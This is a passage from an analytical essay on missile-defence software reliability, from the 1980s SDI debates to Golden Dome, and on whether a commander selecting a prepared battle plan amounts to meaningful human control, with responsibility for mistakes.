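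Engineers can build systems that keep working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when people could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. An enemy attack on the computers and their links would violate all of these conditions.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that realistic tests are impossible. With such tests, engineers could discover many of their wrong assumptions beforehand and would have less to repair in battle. Without them, engineers might build software that works but be unable to know that it does.

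In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that the United States could not fulfil Reagan's hope of giving up nuclear deterrence unless it trusted the software. Danny Cohen, who led the Eastport group, thought any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment, according to Adams. The two men therefore disagreed partly about how good the defence had to be. A system with a one in four chance of failing completely could still make an attacker hesitate, but a country that had given up its nuclear weapons could not depend on it.

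### The Eastport group's answer

The Eastport Study Group accepted much of this, agreeing that software of this size would contain errors and that engineers faced fairly inflexible limits on how complex and reliable they could make it. It proposed changing the system so that the software had less to do and an error did less harm.

The group's example was the Space Shuttle. Errors in its software had delayed launches, but none had appeared in the code that was critical for ascent or descent. OTA's account of the same software was less reassuring, because a program added to make the system safer had caused a failure. Four computers ran identical programs, and a fifth ran this different one as a back-up. Twenty minutes before an early launch, the back-up failed to synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

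Eastport also proposed a way to judge the defence without a full test. The United States has never tested a full nuclear attack, but it trusts its missiles because they work independently. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of them to hit in a war. Eastport wanted the defence's battle groups to be nearly independent too, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform.

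This is a good answer to errors that arise when many computers coordinate under a heavy load, but a much weaker one to an error that every computer shares. Suppose that 100 interceptors each have an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and the number will almost never fall below 60. If they all run the same program, and the 20 percent is the chance that the enemy does something the program can't handle, the average is still 80, but there is a one in five chance that none of them works.

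Giving the battle groups different programs would reduce this risk but cost more. Programmers working from the same mistaken description of the enemy could also still make the same error.

### The OTA finding and the Heritage rebuttal

OTA's 1988 study was closer to Parnas's view than to the Eastport group's. It concluded that there was a "significant probability" that a software error would cause a catastrophic failure in the system's first battle. It defined a catastrophic failure as one in which the defence achieved 10 percent or less of what its designers expected, such as stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000.

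Parnas sat on OTA's advisory panel, so the two judgements are not fully independent. But the panel also included O'Dean Judd, who became chief scientist of the SDI programme, and OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions.

OTA reached its finding by asking why people trust other large systems. It compared SDI with the US telephone network and with Safeguard:

| Reason to trust the software | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
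|---|---|---|---|
| Years of hard use | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that rarely change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Not yet known |
| A disciplined development process | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

Engineers from AT&T's Bell Laboratories told Congress that new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably at first, and that its software had about one error per thousand lines when it went into service, despite extensive testing. At that rate, a missile defence with 10 million lines of code would start with about 10,000 errors, most of them minor. Telephone engineers can find serious errors in daily use and reroute calls while they fix them.

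OTA did not put a number on its "significant probability" of failure, and readers on both sides misinterpreted it. Some newspapers wrote that the defence would probably fail. OTA's director and the head of SDI replied in a joint letter that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. The Heritage Foundation then made the opposite mistake, concluding in July 1988 that the chance of failure was remote. OTA had described the probability as large enough to take seriously, which could mean 10 percent or 40 percent, but hardly one in a million.

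Heritage made a more substantial case in its 1989 paper, arguing that critics were thinking of one huge program on a central computer, whereas a decentralised system would use many small programs. If one part failed, the others would keep working. Heritage estimated that the battle management software would need 4 to 6 million lines of code and the whole of Brilliant Pebbles 700,000. By its count, the Navy's Aegis system already used 16 million.

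Smaller programs are easier to get right, which weakens the objection about size. But the comparison with Aegis is weak, because OTA put that system's combat software at about 2 million instructions. One error could also disable all of the thousands of Brilliant Pebbles, because they would run the same code.

Heritage also pointed to Delta 180, an experiment in September 1986 in which one spacecraft tracked and rammed another. The experiment's million lines of code took six months to write and worked the first time. This is evidence against the view that new software always fails at first. But the experimenters had launched the target themselves, so they knew what it was and that it would not try to deceive them.

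Heritage correctly observed that a program processes simulated data the same way as real data. Engineers can therefore test it against all sorts of simulated attacks and even insert errors deliberately to see whether it recovers. This makes simulation very useful for finding mistakes in the code, but not for finding mistakes in how the simulation represents the enemy.

Heritage's fairest complaint was about a double standard, since governments rely on nuclear forces that nobody has tested in a full-scale war either. Eastport's point about independence explains part of the difference. The tasks also differ, because a nuclear force can deter an attack even if half its missiles fail, but a defence of cities fails at its main task if it lets half the warheads through. If the defence only has to make an attacker less confident, the standards should be much closer. OTA accepted that a defence that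 passed all its peacetime tests might deter an attack, even if nobody knew whether it would work.

### What has changed since the 1980s

Later research supports Parnas's doubts about testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, concluded that statistical tests would take far too long to establish the reliability of such software, even if it can tolerate faults.

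To show with 95 percent confidence that missile defence software fails in fewer than one battle in 100, engineers need about 300 simulated battles without a failure. A computer can easily run that many, but the result applies only if the simulated battles resemble the real one. Parnas (2011) wrote in a set of slides that test cases must match actual use, and that this is very difficult to achieve.

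Simulation also can't rule out mistaken firing in peacetime. Ruling it out takes decades of watching real launches, and each software change during those decades weakens the evidence gathered before it.

Engineers have since become less willing to trust software just because its developers followed good procedures. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that a system is dependable. For a battle plan, they could list the few properties that matter most, such as "no interceptor launches without a valid order", and show separately that the software has each one.

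Machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument, is the strongest evidence of this kind. By 1985, Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the size of the software is much less of an obstacle than it was.

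Proof could therefore deal with many of the errors that worried OTA. Engineers could prove that the software never exceeds its limit on shots, that it obeys an order to stop, or that two satellites with the same data choose the same targets. But Parnas's first premise still holds, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong about the enemy. A proof could not have prevented the false warning of 1983, which was triggered by sunlight reaching a Soviet satellite's sensors.

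The AI that Parnas criticised followed rules of thumb that programmers had collected from experts, and he thought one could never know when it would fail. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Machine learning does not need such an expert, because it can find patterns in sensor data, but it does need training examples, and an enemy can build decoys that differ from all of them.

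AI may be more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan before an enemy exploits them. It could search millions of simulated attacks for one that stays below a trigger rule's threshold or uses up the interceptors held in reserve. It could also find a software error during a battle and write a correction within minutes, which would weaken Parnas's third premise. But the commander would then have to trust untested code during a nuclear attack.

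Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said the programme's first two large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the programme office had tried (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Gibson wanted to learn where the system fails and planned bigger tests over the following year, if Congress provided the money.

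Testing the software this early follows the advice Eastport gave in 1985. The tests are more realistic than simulation alone because they connect actual equipment. But officials have released few details, so outsiders can't tell how many targets there were or whether the tests included attempts to deceive the sensors. They can't have included interceptors in orbit, because flight trials of those aren't due to begin until 2027. The tests are therefore good evidence that the programme takes software seriously, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about how the software would perform in a boost-phase battle.

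### Choosing the wrong plan

The warning can be real, the plans sound and the software correct, and the commander can still select the wrong plan. Take *Limited attack* and *Mass attack*, two of the plans on the imagined console. Suppose that 20 interceptors are within reach and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. *Limited attack* fires two interceptors at each of up to four missiles and keeps at least 12 in reserve. *Mass attack* fires one at every missile until none are left. On average, they would stop this many missiles:

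| Plan selected | If 4 missiles rise | If 20 missiles rise |
|---|---|---|
| *Limited attack* | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| *Mass attack* | 3.2 | 16 |

Mistakenly choosing *Mass attack* against four missiles lets through 0.6 more missiles than necessary, while mistakenly choosing *Limited attack* against 20 lets through 12 more. On these figures, the commander should choose *Mass attack* whenever the chance of a large attack is above 5 percent. It is much better for officers to calculate this in advance and teach the answer than for the commander to work it out in 20 seconds.

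The best choice of plan changes if the enemy expects it. An attacker could launch 20 cheap rockets first and 20 real missiles shortly afterwards. *Mass attack* would leave no interceptors for the real missiles, while *Limited attack* would leave 12, enough to stop nine or ten missiles if the commander then released them all.

A commander who has fired too few interceptors can launch more, but must act quickly because delay reduces the number that can arrive in time. If the missiles burn for five minutes and the first interceptors leave after 58 seconds, about three quarters of the remaining interceptors can still arrive in time when launched 30 seconds later. If the missiles burn for three minutes, a similar delay leaves only a little over half. A commander who has fired too many can't get them back, although an order to abort may save a peaceful rocket.

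Merging the plans is one way to avoid a wrong selection. The software could fire two interceptors at each missile while there are few missiles, and switch to one interceptor per missile when the number grows. The commander would then decide only whether the attack is real. But the software would rely entirely on its count of missiles, which an error can distort and an attacker can manipulate.

The midcourse phase gives a commander minutes to notice a problem. It would help if the console compared the number of missiles destroyed with the number the plan should have destroyed by then. If the plan should have destroyed 16 and the sensors report three destroyed, something has gone wrong. The commander could not tell from these numbers alone whether the plan, the software or the sensors were at fault, and switching plans would help only if the plan was at fault.

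## Whether selecting a plan counts as human control

A commander who selects *Mass attack* gives one order, and the software then makes hundreds of choices that nobody reviews. People disagree about whether the commander still controls the battle, and about who is responsible if it goes wrong.

Much of the debate uses the term "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, when he called for such control over "individual attacks". Wood (2026) writes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the group said little about what this would require. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some governments thought the older term had become too political.

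Control and responsibility are related but different. A person controls a weapon if their choices determine what it does, and is responsible for the result if it is fair to hold them to account for it. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but not where the bullets land, and is still responsible if a bullet hits someone.

### The argument for yes

The case for calling a prepared plan human control has three premises and a conclusion:

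1. People decide in advance what the defence should achieve and what limits it must respect.
2. The software stays within those limits.
3. The situation is one that those people foresaw.
4. Therefore, what the software does is their doing.

Wood gives the everyday example of a thermostat that someone sets to 72°F. The thermostat turns the heating on and off without anyone's approval, but the person who set it controls the temperature. This remains true if the thermostat is too complex for its owner to follow each adjustment, or if the owner can change the setting only in the morning.

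Wood thinks weapons that nobody can stop after launch can also be under human control. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which a machine carries them out. On this view, human control requires people in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the British Parliament describes AI less reassuringly, as a technology that replaces a person's control of a specific function with a machine's. Both descriptions can be true of a missile defence system. The software replaces the officers who would otherwise assign interceptors to missiles, but it may still serve the aim a commander chose.

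Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, goes further than Wood and argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could count as outside human control. But under that definition, even a defence that its operators didn't understand at all would count as under human control, so the term would no longer distinguish one weapon from another. Deveraux's practical requirements are certified operators, clear authority to fire, restrictions for each mission and an investigation after every mistake. These are more useful than the definition because a real defence could fail to meet them, so they can help to separate good control from bad.

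The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion is about "those people", who include the officers who write the plan, the engineers who program it, whoever raises the alert and the commander who selects the plan. The argument might show that people control the defence without showing that the commander on duty does.

### Who sets the limits

People can limit a weapon in advance in many ways. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, waited on the seabed and launched a torpedo at submarines, but it was designed not to attack surface ships. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or switch it on only at night. They could also require matching readings from several kinds of sensor before it attacks.

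Missile defence suits such limits well, as the six-hour order for a single region and the advance clearing of peaceful rockets illustrate.

Some limits in a plan may be ones that nobody really decided on, such as a launch count that a programmer made up. A commander who chooses among three plans also has no say in which three are on the screen. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* treats control over the "choice architecture" (how the options are arranged) as one of the things that make a decision a person's own. By that standard, a commander who helped draw up the options has much more control than one who only picks from them.

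Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that final approval comes too late, because the software has by then positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human few options. Since approving every earlier step would take too long, they want to build the commander's intent into the software, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

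They describe the software's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often a type of behaviour changes. Long-term aims and policy limits have low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each type. Its simplest form would be

S(f) = W(f) × A(f),

where S(f) is what the system actually does. In a missile defence, the list of places to defend would have a low frequency, and the choice of interceptor for each missile a high one. A weight near 1 preserves a type of behaviour, while a weight near 0 suppresses it. If the software kept switching interceptors between targets, a commander could give those rapid changes a lower weight.

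Annett and Giordano's proposal is closer to an analogy than a method. They don't explain how an officer would turn "protect command posts first" into a weight, or how anyone would check that the weight had the intended effect. They also want authority to vary by degrees, which does not suit a rule such as "never fire at a cleared rocket". Their argument for putting human judgement into the plan is still good, because someone who writes a rule for reserves affects the battle more than someone who approves the twentieth shot.

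### Whether the software stays within them

Software errors could make the second premise false, but machine-checked proofs could rule out some of these errors. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because they could end up following rules that no person set.

Software can apply some limits much more easily than others. A limit of 12 interceptors only requires counting, but software can't directly apply "fire only if this is an attack" because it has data about rising objects, not about anyone's intentions. Somebody has to translate that instruction into something measurable, such as four launches in a minute, and the translation may be wrong.

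The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in 2018, which Wood discusses at length. It has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: its actions can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them.

They doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the tracking condition, because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally in their surroundings.

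Wood returns to the thermostat to answer them. Suppose a smart thermostat cools the room because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. The owner forgot about the colleague, and the thermostat did not respond to the colleague's needs, but it was under its owner's control all along.

I think this shows that control doesn't require tracking, but also that control guarantees little, because the colleague is ill either way. Wood accepts that human control does not by itself make a weapon acceptable. If a missile defence destroys a research rocket because nobody updated the list of cleared launches, it may have been under human control the whole time, but that would do little to reassure the country that launched the rocket.

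Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) uses close-in weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's last defence, as a military example. These weapons fire at anything that meets criteria such as speed and angle of approach, for which operators set the minimum and maximum values. Schraagen argues that such bounds make human control possible. But the weapons will also destroy a friendly object that meets the criteria, so software can stay within the operators' limits and still produce a result nobody wanted.

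### Whether anyone foresaw the situation

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported five missile launches. Someone writing a rule to fire at the fourth launch would have foreseen five launches on a screen, but probably not the sunlight on clouds that caused the false alarm. The third premise is therefore true if people only have to foresee the data, but false if they have to foresee what is happening. The argument depends on the stricter meaning, because a person who approves firing at missiles has not approved firing at reflections.

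Wood would reply that nobody controls every outcome of an action. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building knows that civilians might be inside, and a mistake does not mean that the soldier had no control of the grenade. Likewise, the people who write a trigger rule don't have to predict each false alarm, but they do have to know that false alarms happen, estimate how often, and take precautions. This reply is fair for known kinds of error but weaker for errors that nobody thought of, since no one can weigh a risk without knowing about it.

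The most detailed proposal for deciding in advance is the "advance control directive" in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023). It would record what a commander has authorised an autonomous system to do when people cannot intervene. The idea is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also set out legal duties, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep for later review.

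Devitt proposes slowing fast systems down in simulation before anyone signs, so that commanders can work through each decision with lawyers, engineers and other experts. A three-minute boost-phase battle could take an afternoon to work through. The commander would be morally responsible only if they were free from coercion and manipulation, knew the likely consequences, and were able to do the job, which includes reasoning about probabilities.

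The medical comparison supports this emphasis on preparation. An advance care directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it repeatedly with experts than if it followed a single conversation. But a lot of evidence also shows that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways hard to discuss beforehand.

Devitt takes that record seriously but points out that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not deviate from the agreement. The restriction helps, since a missile defence has a much narrower task than a hospital. But consistency can also be a drawback, because a doctor who sees that a directive does not fit the case can ask the family, while software continues unless somebody has written a rule to stop it.

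A plan may rest on a false assumption even when each of its assumptions is likely to be true. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, such as a working satellite link and an up-to-date list of cleared rockets, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true on the day. The chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Many false assumptions would be harmless, but the plan should state what the software does if an important one is false.

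The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because a patient consents to what happens to their own body, whereas a commander authorises acts that affect other people. Devitt notes that a commander still risks legal responsibility and lasting guilt. But the commander's willingness to bear those burdens can't replace other people's consent, so the authority for an advance control directive would have to come from the government and the law.

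### Whether the final choice is a formality

Critics doubt that a decision made within seconds is a real decision. Devitt quotes Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that people who authorise lethal force need training, information and enough time to deliberate. Devitt also reports that in 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with the ability to step in and switch them off in time. Deveraux quotes Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who argue that many such systems are too fast for anyone to challenge. ARI cites research on air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who described human control in existing systems as "meaning-less".

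A prepared plan partly answers this objection because most of the deliberation happens before the attack. The commander at the imagined console must judge within 20 seconds whether the attack is real, but does not have to devise a strategy in that time. Twenty seconds is still very short, although training can prepare someone to make this judgment.

Drills could show whether the commander's choice is a formality. Suppose the console recommends firing in 200 drills, and half of them are false alarms with some sign of the error on the screen. A commander who confirms all 200 recommendations changes nothing. One who confirms 95 of the 100 real attacks and only 10 of the false alarms prevents 90 mistaken launches but misses 5 real attacks. That commander clearly affects the outcome, though whether the result is better depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

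Software recommendations can make it more likely that a person's choice of plan is a formality. Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to let a machine decide for them. The main example of a will-offloading system is decision-support software that gives its recommendation before the person has thought about the case. A person who simply defers to it does not have meaningful control, even if they make every final choice.

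The distinction implies that a missile defence trigger rule that a commander wrote and understood could be under more human control than a console that highlights *Mass attack* for a tired officer to confirm by pressing a button. The evidence on automation bias makes this plausible.

### The five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress.

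In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik explains that five seconds is meant to allow some thought without letting the information get too old. In studies of drivers who took back control from automated cars, people needed about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less. Separate research on combat identification found that delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

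The evidence for a figure as precise as five seconds is thin. A driver looks at a familiar kind of scene through the windscreen, while a missile defence commander has to infer an enemy's intentions from symbols on a screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts that five seconds might not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, when the Patriot operator had less than ten. The proposal sets a minimum, and commanders could require more time.

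Time-critical defences would be exempt. Viteznik's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming anti-tank weapons within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down shells and rockets within seconds of detecting them. The first reason is that physics sets the time limit, and a tank that waited five seconds would already have been hit. The second is that these systems target projectiles in flight rather than people or vehicles.

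A boost-phase defence would probably qualify as well, because the exemption covers other systems that stop incoming weapons. But the reasons for exempting it are weaker. In the earlier example of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, a five-second pause shortens the interceptor's reach from 810 km to 780 km. The defender would need about 8 percent more satellites to compensate ((810 ÷ 780)² ≈ 1.08), which is expensive but feasible. A rising rocket may also be carrying a satellite, whereas an anti-tank missile flying at a tank is certainly a weapon.

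It would therefore make sense to apply the minimum time to the decision to open fire and exempt the individual shots that follow. The clock should also restart whenever the recommendation changes. On the imagined console, the highlight moved to *Mass attack* at 43 seconds, ten seconds before the commander's order at 53 seconds. If it had moved at 50 seconds, the commander would have had three seconds, and a five-second rule would have delayed the order to 55 seconds.

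### Who answers for a mistake

If the defence destroys a peaceful rocket, the people who wrote the plan might say that their rule was sound but somebody failed to update the list of cleared launches. The commander who selected the plan might say that the screen showed an attack, and the officer who raised the alert might say that the intelligence justified it. All of them may be telling the truth, and each has a reason to blame the others.

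*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* calls this kind of arrangement "distributed agency" because the decision comes from many places and connected systems. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* considers passive oversight and diffuse responsibility the most dangerous conditions for command.

People may also blame the wrong person. Devitt uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a soldier who takes the blame although a complex system left little room for judgement, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Devitt thinks people in this position are not responsible, because they lacked the freedom, knowledge or ability to decide.

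The usual reply is that somebody must always be responsible. Deveraux notes that governments in the UN's expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. This is a good principle, but it doesn't specify which person is responsible. Devitt's directive would separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Annett and Giordano would extend responsibility to the people who configure and validate the software. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that everyone involved in design and training learns from each error.

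People can fairly be held accountable for the questions they had the time and knowledge to answer. The people who wrote the plan would be responsible for whether its rules suited the attacks they had in mind and whether they tested those rules properly. The officer who raised the alert would be responsible for its length, its justification and the state of the lists. The commander on duty would be responsible for whether the evidence on the screen supported opening fire.

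Some mistakes will still fall outside everyone's assigned role, so one senior officer should formally take responsibility for the whole arrangement. Devitt suggests that higher commanders accept ultimate responsibility for every directive under their command. They would need to understand each directive's main decision points, though they couldn't know it as well as the person who prepared it.

### General rules and particular cases

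Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, not just overall operations. Selecting a plan for a whole battle seems not to meet this standard. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted by Deveraux, gives a reason for such caution when he says that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context, often political, which is very hard to program.

Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a ban in disguise. It would rule out many existing missile defences, and arguably any weapon that scatters several warheads over an area. In international law, an "attack" can also mean a larger operation, not just a single strike. These objections show that the demand is stricter than current practice, but not that it is mistaken. Someone who supports it could apply it to most weapons and exempt missile defence, much as ARI does with its five-second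 rule.

Missile defence also avoids many of the hardest distinctions, because a missile can't surrender or be wounded, and the software doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer. But political context still matters before the first shot, for instance if the other country's leaders have just offered to negotiate. This is a strong reason to keep a person in the decision to open fire, even if nobody reviews the shots that follow.

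When interceptors run short, software that follows a general formula may stop defending a city under heavy attack to save more elsewhere. The people who wrote the plan accepted the formula, but they may never have considered that city and that attack. Rehearsals should therefore include cases in which the formula gives an answer that people find unacceptable, so that planners can add a fixed rule or decide to accept the result anyway.

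### Targets without people aboard

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not cover an interceptor aimed at a missile, although the call for human supervision would still apply. Deveraux observes that defensive autonomy is less controversial, and that a fight between drones differs morally from one in which people die, because the losers are replaceable machines.

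This does lower the standard. In the earlier example, a mistaken shot did a thousandth as much harm as a missed attack, so firing was justified if the probability of a real attack was above about 0.1 percent. If a ship might instead shoot down an airliner carrying as many people as a real cruise missile would kill, the two mistakes are equally harmful, and the same formula gives a threshold of 50 percent.

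Assessing the rule therefore means considering everything that could meet its conditions, not only the intended target. In 2003, Patriot crews expecting missiles shot down two crewed aircraft. A boost-phase defence is less likely to encounter an airliner, but it could encounter a rocket carrying astronauts.

The risk of escalation raises the standard for human control even if nobody is aboard the target. An officer at a console may be able to judge whether a track is real, but is not in a position to decide how much risk of war with Russia or China is acceptable. The president and other senior officials have to decide that beforehand, for example by specifying which countries' rockets the software may attack at each alert status.

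Even when the defence makes no mistake, an interceptor may break up a rising missile without destroying its warhead, which could then fall short of its target and land in another country. Nobody can weigh that country's safety against an American city's in 20 seconds, but a government could consider the question for months when preparing a plan, and perhaps consult the country concerned. On this question, a prepared plan allows better human judgement than a live decision.

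### Three commanders

Imagine three commanders whose defence destroys four rockets that turn out to be part of an unannounced exercise.

- The *author* wrote the plan with engineers, rehearsed it for months, and took 20 seconds to judge the evidence before confirming it.
- The *substitute* took over from a sick colleague, had never seen the plans before, and confirmed the highlighted one.
- The *absent officer* raised the alert a day earlier and was asleep when the fourth launch set off the trigger rule.

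| View of control | Author | Substitute | Absent officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software extends a person's will | Yes | No, for lack of competence | Yes, if the officer understood the rule and limited the alert |
| An advance directive authorises the action | Yes | No, for lack of knowledge | Only if a directive covered this alert |
| The software contains the commander's intent | Yes | The plan's authors have control | The plan's authors have control |
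| People supervise and can stop the attack | Yes, if an order to stop arrives in time | Doubtful | No, unless somebody else was watching |
| People control each attack | Only if the four shots count as one attack | Same, but with little understanding | No |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably | Tracing to the plan's authors at most | Tracing perhaps, but poor tracking |

On every view, the person who wrote the plan has the best claim to control and is responsible for the mistake, though not necessarily to blame for it. If two satellites agreed and nobody had announced a launch, the decision may have been reasonable.

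The substitute made the last human choice but understood little of it. Wood and Devitt would both deny that this is adequate control. Responsibility falls mainly on whoever put an untrained officer at the console, although the substitute should have said they were not ready.

The absent officer is the most difficult case. On Wood's view, this officer could have more control than the substitute, despite being asleep. The 1987 law would probably reverse that ranking, because it requires an affirmative decision to open fire but sets no standard for how well the person understands that decision. Each ranking has some support, since the absent officer may have understood the rule better, but only the substitute could have noticed that something was wrong that night.

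The absent officer is responsible for accepting a risk. If a trigger rule mistakes one harmless launch in 10,000 for an attack, as assumed earlier, a day on alert has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of causing a mistaken battle. Accepting that risk may be reasonable when an attack seems likely, but reckless otherwise. The officer's claim to control would be much stronger if the alert expired after a few hours, a rehearsed directive covered it, and a trained colleague stayed at the console with the power to stop the software.
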